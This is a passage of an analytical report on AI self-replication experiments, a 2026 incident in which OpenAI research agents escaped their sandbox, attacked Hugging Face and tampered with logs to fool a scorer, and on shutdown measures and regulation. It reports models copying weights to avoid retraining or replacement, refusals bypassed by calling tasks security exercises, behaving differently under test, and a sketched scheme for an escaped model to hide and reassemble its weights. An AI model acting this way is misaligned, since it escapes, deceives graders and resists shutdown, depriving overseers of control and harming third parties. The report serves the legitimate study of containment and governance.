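An agent can partly get around the shortage by copying itself without the model's weights. In the design by Guan and colleagues, copies on machines without GPUs send their requests to copies that have them. *Personality self replicators*, a forum essay, considers a version of this for personal assistants. The agent copies its software and the files that make up its character, but not the enormous file of weights, so the copies are small enough to fit on almost any machine.

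The small copies also depend entirely on whoever runs the model. If a company runs it, the company can refuse their requests, and if they rely on hijacked GPU servers, defenders can concentrate on those servers. Guan and colleagues correctly stress that their worm has no single point of failure, but only five of their 33 machines were GPU hosts. In a real network like this one, clearing those five would leave the copies on the other 28 without a model to choose their next actions, unless they could reach a GPU elsewhere. The number of small copies would therefore be a poor measure of how hard the worm was to stop.

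### Televisions and ovens

The shortage would matter much less if a worm could run on ordinary household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for Anthropic, argue that this may be only months away for devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Such devices are numerous and often poorly secured. Kimwolf, a network of devices hijacked by criminals, had more than two million at its peak, mostly television boxes (AFP, *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026).

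The two researchers tested parts of the problem separately. In one test, a model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes another test, in which they ran a 26-billion-weight model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second.

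That is extremely slow. If breaking into one new device takes 300 requests to the model and each answer is 400 tokens long, the 15 boxes would need about three and a half days just to write the answers (120,000 / 0.39 ≈ 308,000 seconds). This fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a worm would take days to double in number.

Their third test measured spreading across eight simulated Android devices, with a connection deliberately left open so that the agent did not have to defeat any security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and ran on a separate server, because the devices could not hold it. It installed a model about a ninetieth of its size on them instead. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's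 help.

The models that could do the whole job were too large to fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's present ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon after. The forecast is plausible, since Palisade's results show similar progress. Qwen3.5-35B never copied itself, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. But the forecast concerns a simplified test, and a model would at least have to break into a real device first.

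If they are right, this would be a more serious case than the GPU worms, because hardly anyone monitors television boxes. Neglect would protect such a worm, as it protected Conficker, and the worm would also have some ability to find new methods. It would probably not be very capable, but it might not need to be if few people were trying to remove it.

### Ability and inclination

All these experiments measured whether a model can copy itself when someone wants it to. The prompts in Palisade's tests asked for a copy, and Guan and his colleagues built their software to spread. Papernot says in The Standard that the agent can replicate once it is running, but that a human launches it.

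Models sometimes refuse the basic test. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 77 of 124 runs, GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82 and Opus 4.6 in four of 40. Counting refusals as failures would reduce GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to about 15%. But refusals offer little protection against a determined person. Palisade could often overcome Qwen's refusals by describing the job as a security exercise, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

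It is less clear how often a model would copy itself without such an instruction. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". That prompt doesn't mention copying, so the models had to come up with it as a way to survive. But the prompt does tell them to survive, so the result doesn't show that they would try to survive without being told.

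Palisade summarises three other experiments. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of servers and put them under pressure at work, and more than half tried to replicate. This may be less sinister than it sounds, because starting another copy of a program is a normal way to handle heavy load on such a cluster. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

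The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests, even though models' success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Together, these results suggest that present models seldom try to copy themselves unless something in the situation gives them a reason. This is moderately reassuring about models escaping on their own initiative, but hardly at all about AI worms, because it takes only one person to launch a worm and people have been doing so since 1988.

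### Doubts about the evidence

Uuk and colleagues are much more cautious about replication than the experimenters. For their October 2026 review of 19 studies, three of the team independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Only two studies concerned autonomous replication. One provided weak evidence that AI can do it and the other weak evidence that it can't, so the team rated the evidence "speculative". They rated the evidence on most of the other properties they examined, including strategic deception and self-preservation, one step higher, as "weakly plausible".

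The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and it is out of date. The search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models only up to the middle of that year. Opus 4, which was new then, succeeded in 6% of runs in Palisade's test. The 2026 experiments fill some of the gaps by testing the whole sequence instead of its parts.

The experiments would probably still be weak on the third question, whether their results would hold in the real world, because all of them used machines that the researchers had made easy to attack. Uuk and colleagues recognise that better evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, because the only fully realistic test of an AI worm would be to release one.

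Security experts have had mixed reactions. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports for Live Science that some do not think the Toronto team's worm is a reason to panic. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that Anthropic's findings were unsurprising and consistent with other recent work, but that nobody had independently verified them. He thinks people who use AI to improve their own attacks are the bigger threat for now. AFP adds that Anthropic's critics accuse it of stoking fears to encourage rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. That accusation is a good reason to want the results checked, but Palisade and the Toronto team have no such rivals, and their results support the same conclusion.

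Some forecasts go well beyond these experiments. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. The experiments make it plausible that agents could spread through neglected machines, but they don't test whether agents could keep control of those machines against engineers who were studying them, which a lasting takeover would require.

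No replicating AI seems to have established itself outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues say that nobody has deployed their worm outside its test network. Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Agents have broken into real companies' systems, but that is different from a copy surviving on its own. When failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the Secretary of Homeland Security said that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was the cause. The explanations that have emerged are more ordinary, according to IBTimes UK, and include a router installation at the aviation authority and a software bug at the bank.

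A replicator may exist without anyone having noticed, since even PlugX turned out to be far more widespread than Sekoia had expected. An AI that needed GPU servers would be much harder to miss. One that ran on television boxes could stay hidden for longer, but on Anthropic's evidence the models that fit on such devices cannot yet spread by themselves.

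## Escaped AI agents in 2026 and the means of stopping them

In the self-replication experiments, researchers chose the machines that the agents would attack. But in July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website and had no part in any experiment. People had to notice the agents and stop them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers in order to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but an unreleased research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

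In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents reached the internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with their tasks, and from 11 to 13 July they worked their way into its systems. They ran commands on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters.

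Hard test questions seem to have been the main cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own tests, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to join the board. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do.

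At OpenAI's request, two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the result, partly by tampering with logs.

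The agents tried to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they also tried to deceive human reviewers. They were skilled, numerous and well organised, but their success on a test is weak evidence of how they would do against people trying to track them down.

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, though other agents had already left their sandboxes. The Decoder reports that METR notes similar incidents reported by Anthropic, in which agents got out to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

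### Eight weeks of warnings

Agents had reached the internet from OpenAI's research environment by 26 May, 55 days before the company shut the evaluation down. OpenAI had several chances to stop them during those 55 days.

In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting internet access they were not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed the message board, but those on call said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the internal service that supplied them with software, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The investigators took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and let the cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after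 midnight on 8 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its data was affected. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about a separate break-in on its own systems. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same intruder, had already done so.

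| What the agents did | Date of breach | Date noticed | How it ended | Copy of the model left outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from the research environment | By 26 May | About the same time, by one internal team | OpenAI describes no shutdown at the time | None described |
| Took administrator control of an internal software service | 26 June | 27 June (odd activity), 5 July (the takeover) | Staff took the service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it | None described |
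| Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | 8 July (internet), 11 July (Hugging Face) | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face cancelled stolen credentials, and OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July | None described |
| Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | Staff deleted the agents' accounts and began rebuilding the systems | None described |

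About nine days passed between the first command on a Hugging Face machine and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. That is close to the ten days that Palisade cites as typical of ordinary break-ins.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious. OpenAI says its present monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, though the system's designers now know what to look for. But the 27 June alarm also reached people promptly, and they misjudged it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this rule may help more than a better alarm.

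Most of this history comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI hired, helped check the main findings. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes both the early warnings and the shutdown.

### Why OpenAI could still switch them off

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the agents without much trouble. In the first hours of 20 July, staff ended six processes agents had set up, removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, and disabled the 311 storage areas that made up the message board. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outside network access. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the research model's family and had locked away the weights. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model and models derived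 from it.

It could do this because the agents' model ran on OpenAI's own computers. The part of the operation on Hugging Face's machines was mainly a small script that checked every five seconds for new orders from the agents, carried them out and sent back the results. The agents could do plenty of damage through this script, but stopping them at OpenAI would end the attack because the script would receive no more orders.

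So containment failed, but the agents never became uncontained in the sense used here. OpenAI describes scripts, stolen files and hijacked accounts outside its systems, but no copy of the model. The episode also does not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, because regaining control was fairly easy. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but for weeks, like Wiener's factory owner, it did not know that it needed to.

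This is only moderately reassuring. The agents left no copy of their model outside, but a copy would not have helped them pass the test, so they had little reason to make one. On 19 July, agents had administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. If they had wanted to survive, they might have used it to steal weights or obstruct the people shutting them down. The shutdown shows that OpenAI could stop agents that were not trying to avoid being shut down.

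On 29 July, six days after reporting that it had shut down the model family, OpenAI found another version still running and switched that off too. OpenAI took nine days to find every copy on its own computers, and finding copies on other people's computers would presumably take much longer.

### What an independent AI would still need

If the agents had copied their model to rented or hijacked servers, locking down OpenAI's own data centres would not have affected the copies. To stop them, people would have had to attack whatever the copies depended on.

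Gruetzemacher, whose emergency plan is based on the difference between costly and impossible recovery, lists five such dependencies: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He argues that an AI needs all five to operate worldwide for long, though it might survive locally with fewer. Factories and robots matter only if the AI has to replace its own worn-out hardware. If people don't know about the AI, or are willing to keep hosting it, it can rely on them for repairs.

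He sorts the possible responses into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by closing whole cloud regions or cutting networks. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of services such as electricity. In one of his Class 0 examples, which is very nearly what happened in July, an agent attacks outside networks from its data centre before its operators detect it, shut it down and move later tests somewhere more secure.

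The class of countermeasure needed depends on how capable an escaped AI is and how firmly it has established itself. Gruetzemacher calls an AI that is neither capable nor established a nuisance. A swarm of mediocre agents on cloud servers and household devices may be hard to eradicate because it is so widespread. A highly capable AI that has just escaped is in what he calls the self-exfiltration window, when it still depends on a few machines that people can identify. If they miss that window, they may face a capable, widespread AI that has prepared for their countermeasures.

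Slow detection is a serious problem because the window is the best time to act against an escaped AI, and after nine days that window might already have passed.

### Closing accounts and isolating networks

The least disruptive response is to close the hosting accounts that the AI's servers run on, one at a time. Hosting companies close accounts every day for fraud or unpaid bills, with little harm to anyone else.

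They first have to know which accounts to close. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable clue is traffic to the services that run advanced models. They argue that every step of such an agent's reasoning must pass through one of a few large cloud providers, so investigators can watch for it there. Unusual bills and purchases of computing power would be further clues. Watching traffic would work well against an agent that still calls a company's model over the internet, but less well against one that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked server, as in Palisade's experiments, because its requests need never leave the machine. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local hardware, and that nobody has tried their methods on a confirmed case.

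Hosting companies would have to shut down an escaped AI at almost the same time. Suppose 40 copies of an AI are running on servers at five companies, eight at each, and can double in number every day if servers are available. If four companies close the AI's accounts and the fifth waits for a court order, the remaining eight copies can become 40 again in about two days and eight hours (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3). These numbers are invented, but governments can take a long time to agree even on deleting an unwanted worm, as they did with PlugX.

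If there are too many copies, or they are too well hidden, the next step is to isolate their networks. A university might disconnect its computer centre for a day, or a country might cut off a cloud region. Nobody then has to find each copy to stop it from spreading or receiving help, but every legitimate user is cut off too. Gruetzemacher expects the disruption to increase sharply at this point. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three, so there may be few steps between closing one building and restricting a large part of the network. A capable AI might also have moved to household devices, which these measures would miss.

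### Hunting the copies

Other software might find and remove copies faster than people can. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines this idea and two more drastic ones for RAND, an American research institute. He considers only the worst case, in which an AI has spread or soon will spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, and only responses the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

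One proposal is a "hunter/killer" AI that would break into the machines where the rogue AI is running and delete it. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge. But it would have to be very good at breaking into computers and adapting to a clever opponent, and people would have to keep control of it. Vermeer doubts that it could meet all these requirements at once. Having to ask permission may make it too slow to beat the rogue AI, but it may become a second problem if it can act without asking.

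The other proposal is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power so that the AI can't. They would not need to find the AI to do this. Vermeer would like them to have an off switch, but treats it as optional because the AI might find and use it. Releasing them without one would certainly cause trouble, even though the AI might turn out to be containable. The vermin would also slow down every legitimate program on the same machines, including the defenders' own.

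Vermeer thinks software of this kind is more likely to work than his other two options, but stresses that it is highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use it for cleanup once cruder measures had halted the AI, because hunting takes longer than cutting a cable.

### Shutting down parts of the internet

Shutting down the internet would stop copies of an AI from spreading or coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it and finds that none would work completely.

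The first is to disrupt routing, the system by which networks tell one another where to send data. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to do this. An AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

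The second is to shut down the directory that turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. This would be easier to arrange, because twelve organisations run its 13 root servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Many computers keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The greater difficulty is that an AI could store the addresses it needed and carry on. Most people would lose the use of the internet, because they rely on the directory instead of remembering long numbers.

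The third is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Nobody could disconnect them all in time. But traffic is very concentrated, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of it. Private links and satellites would still carry the rest. Since a one-terabyte model already takes most of a day to send over a good connection, this might slow the spread of large models considerably, but short messages between existing copies would be much harder to stop.

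Each method would contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet, and software built to hunt the copies could not spread through it either. This may be why Vermeer, when he considers combining his options, puts the hunting software before the shutdown. Banks, hospitals, traffic systems and armed forces would also lose a network they rely on.

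### Cutting the power

If people know which data centre an AI is running in, they can stop it by cutting power to that building. Vermeer thinks authorities would probably do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres, or even a region, than to use the last of his three options, a nuclear explosion high above the ground.

Such an explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in any conductor. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse puts 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long (50,000 × 0.01), enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may offer a good deal of shielding. The pulse might therefore wreck the power grid but leave the AI's servers intact. That could still cut off the AI's electricity, along with everyone else's.

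A single explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would be close to its full strength over only about 100,000. Covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land at that strength would take about 150 explosions, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. If the AI had shielded machines or backups, people would have crippled their own ability to fight it. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable at all.

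A deliberate, worldwide power cut would avoid the nuclear risk, but Gruetzemacher expects it to harm billions of people by cutting off medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future, and would require extremely strong evidence and the approval of the highest political leaders. It should generally not be automatic, because a power cut triggered by a false alarm would be a catastrophe.

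Vermeer's gloomy conclusions concern an AI that has already spread worldwide and three remedies that one country might attempt without warning. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating particular networks, and thinks countries could act much more effectively if they had planned together. The study is sometimes taken to show more broadly that nobody could turn off an advanced AI. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), for example, suggests that killing one might mean killing the internet. The study gives good reason to act early, but little evidence about stopping an AI on 40 rented servers.

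### Making sure it stays stopped

People will eventually want to reverse any of these measures, and if a working copy of the AI survives, they may then have to begin again. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which halts the AI, from neutralising the threat, which must happen before anyone restores the network or the power.

The events at OpenAI in July are a small example. Staff rebuilt the compromised software service on 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by a different route within two days. The research model had been in training while earlier agents were using the message board and the internet, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Rebuilding the service closed the old route but left the model inclined to look for another. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain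 administrator access. The agents may not have been planning to survive, but an AI with such a plan could leave many more things behind.

Gruetzemacher imagines an escaped model that splits its weights among thousands of household devices and leaves a small program to follow the news. When the program reads that people are lifting their restrictions, it puts the model back together. Storage would not be a problem, since a one-terabyte model split among 1,000 devices takes up only a gigabyte on each. Gruetzemacher accepts that running the model on those devices would be extremely slow, and the television boxes in Anthropic's test suggest the same. But the program might only need to move the pieces to one good server.

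The sure way to prevent the AI from returning is to keep the restrictions permanently or replace all the equipment it could be on. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would do either unless the damage had already been close to existential. After some months without incident, they would be strongly tempted to assume that the AI was gone.

### What price would be acceptable?

These measures show why the definition of "uncontainable" has to limit the losses people would accept to stop a program. Hardly any program would be uncontainable if people were willing to destroy every computer and power station. But if they would accept no losses at all, even the July agents would count, since OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster and abandon a model. The word is useful only between these extremes, for a program that people could get rid of but whose removal would be worse than living with it.

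Gruetzemacher's suggested rule for finding that point is to use a given class of measures when the AI's damage reaches roughly the damage the measures would do. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out the chance that the measures fail. Suppose an internet shutdown costs $500 billion and has a 20% chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise do $600 billion of damage. On average, the shutdown prevents $120 billion of damage, much less than it costs. It would be worth trying only if the AI would otherwise do more than $2.5 trillion of damage ($500 billion / 0.2). That threshold would be higher still if the shutdown also hampered other ways of fighting the AI, as Vermeer fears.

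Preparation can reduce the harm a shutdown would cause, even if the AI stays the same. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies, partly because leaders who know that the public would survive a shutdown are more likely to order one. Planning can also improve the chance of success. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises organisational readiness and coordination between the many parties involved. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that rehearsed the political decision, with participants playing senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

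This turns a technical question into a political one. Two governments might agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether it was uncontainable, because one would accept a month without the internet and the other wouldn't. They can avoid the confusion by stating what removal would require. Engineers can investigate the claim that nobody could remove an AI without shutting down the internet for a month, whereas someone who says only that nobody could remove it may just mean that a month is too long. An AI that could survive everything people might do, however disruptive, would belong among Gruetzemacher's impossible cases.

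People can also misjudge how much harm a program will do, and so how much they should give up to stop it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew which evaluation was responsible and could have stopped the agents by ending it. This would only have delayed a test, but they didn't think the problem was serious enough to justify the delay.

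## Where laws and company policies draw the line

The main laws and company policies on loss of control can apply before AGI. Their triggers are the computing power used to build a model, a particular dangerous ability, or an event such as the theft of a model's weights. This is closer to drawing the line early than to drawing it at general intelligence, although lawmakers seem to have chosen computing power mainly because it is easy to measure.

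### Computing power

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The legal test is therefore capability, but the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The European Commission can change that threshold, and it can also designate a model below it that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

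*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same threshold and much of the same wording. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

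All three laws also apply only to models with some breadth of ability. The EU rule covers general-purpose models, and the American ones cover models "designed for generality of output". Like the policy definitions of loss of control, they therefore include today's chatbots but probably not an AI that could only break into computers, no matter how much computing power its makers had used.

The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to whether it can spread. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion weights would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's figure and 620 trillion to reach California's. Because 620 trillion tokens is so much text, Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, is very probably outside California's definition. The smaller models that might one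 day run on television boxes would be further outside it. California's legislators foresaw this kind of gap, writing that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

The EU's threshold could also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of its Code of Practice on safety assumed that the duties would apply to between five and 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they suggest exploring thresholds based partly on capability. Raising the figure would keep the law focused on the most advanced models, but that focus doesn't suit the problem of control very well, because a model that can spread by itself doesn't become easier to remove when other companies release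 better ones.

### What the laws then require

Companies can comply with the AI Act's duties on systemic risk by signing the Code, which is voluntary. A company that signs must consider loss of control for every model the duties cover. It writes scenarios of how people might lose control, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The company must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For self-replication, the first tier might be setting up a copy on a machine the model has permission to use, the second breaking into an undefended machine to do so, and the third doing the same against active defenders. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. It may continue to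 develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests have missed something.

Computing power therefore brings a model under the EU rules, and its capabilities largely decide what happens next. The Code also tells companies to consider the tools a model can use, how closely people oversee it, and how vulnerable its surroundings are. This fits the view that there is no single line. The weakness is that each company sets its own tiers and judges its own risks, although it must justify its decisions to the EU's AI Office.

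If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Recall is impossible once the weights are public, so the company's last chance to contain the model is before it publishes them. The Code's security duties also end on publication, because the weights no longer need protection from theft.

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not specify when they must stop. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of these assessments.

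SB 53 mentions a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" only within its definition of catastrophic risk. The evasion must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The damage threshold is close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues set as the lower boundary of loss of control. An agent that nobody could ever remove but that did little harm would not meet the definition. New York's provision is the same. Neither state specifies what counts as evading control, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

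### Events that companies must report

The rules also require companies to report certain events. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the deadlines for the EU.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model or an intruder takes the weights out of secure storage | 5 days, if the breach is serious | 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, on the same condition |
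| A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring | No separate deadline | 15 days, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Loss of control causes a death | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| An incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

For an escaped model, the difference in the first row matters most. A model that had copied its weights to a rented server might do no harm for weeks, and that would be the best time to stop it. The EU Code requires a report during that period, but California's rule on stolen weights does not apply until someone is hurt.

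The July attack on Hugging Face shows the same difference. The Code covers serious cyberattacks and would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report this one, five days after the company learned that its agents were responsible. California's law probably did not require a report, because nobody was injured and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. Its provision on deception might have applied, since the agents tampered with logs to fool an automatic scorer, but lawyers could argue about whether a test's scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

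All these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or its model's part in it or, in New York, when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. So they would not have shortened the nine days in which OpenAI did not know it was responsible.

### Self-replication in company policies

Because California and New York let developers choose their own thresholds, company policies largely determine where the line falls. The two best-known policies once treated self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, and both have since given it a smaller role.

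Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the first version listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, stricter protections against theft and misuse. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" instead, so reaching it no longer required ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether.

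OpenAI made a similar change in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to April 2025. It moved replication from a tracked category, which could delay a release, to a research category, which could not. OpenAI tracked only risks that it judged plausible, measurable and severe, among other conditions, and put those that did not yet qualify in research categories.

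There is a reasonable case for both changes. An escaped model has to do much more than copy itself, and sceptics of rogue replication think misaligned models inside companies would be more dangerous. A model may already need the stronger safeguards because of another ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, in which case a separate threshold for replication adds nothing. A company also can't stop an agent from copying an open-weight model by securing its own weights.

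Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped tying stronger safeguards to replication by April 2025, before models were any good at it. Palisade does not openly criticise them, but its results show how quickly models improved afterwards. On its test, an Anthropic model released in May 2025 succeeded in 6% of runs, and one released in February 2026 succeeded in 81%. By then there was more reason to restore replication as a trigger, but Anthropic dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether in 2026. OpenAI's condition that a risk be measurable is also a weaker reason for not tying safeguards to replication than it was in April 2025, because researchers have since measured the whole sequence, from the break-in to the working copy.

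These results don't show that the original threshold was right, because Palisade's targets were easy and Anthropic's model was installing another company's weights. But if the companies thought copying a model onto an undefended machine was too low a threshold, they could have raised it to defended machines. A threshold that no model has reached requires very little of a company, and it commits the company to act when a model does reach it.

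Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code still lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, so signatories must consider it even if their own policies omit it.

### Ability to undermine control

Other companies focus on whether a model could undermine the people overseeing it. Chin and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers misaligned models that could undermine human control. Meta's 2026 framework covers how the company might lose its ability to understand and oversee its systems. It lists abilities that could lead to this, including doing AI research without human help, recognising tests and monitors, and behaving differently when monitored.

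These abilities are closer to what makes an AI uncontrollable than self-replication is, since a computer worm can copy itself but can't tell when an engineer is watching. They are also harder to test for, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Suppose a model deletes files it should leave alone in 30% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks it takes for tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its makers will measure a rate of about 4% instead of 30% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%).

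Two other companies do not rely on a fixed level of ability. xAI's 2025 framework measures tendencies, such as deception and sycophancy, that might make a loss of control more likely. NAVER, a South Korean company, assesses its models periodically or after a major improvement in performance, but this schedule does not settle in advance how the company should respond to the results.

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. The rule depends on an event, so it applies to weak and strong models alike, and nobody has to decide first whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

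### A threshold on capability or on AGI?

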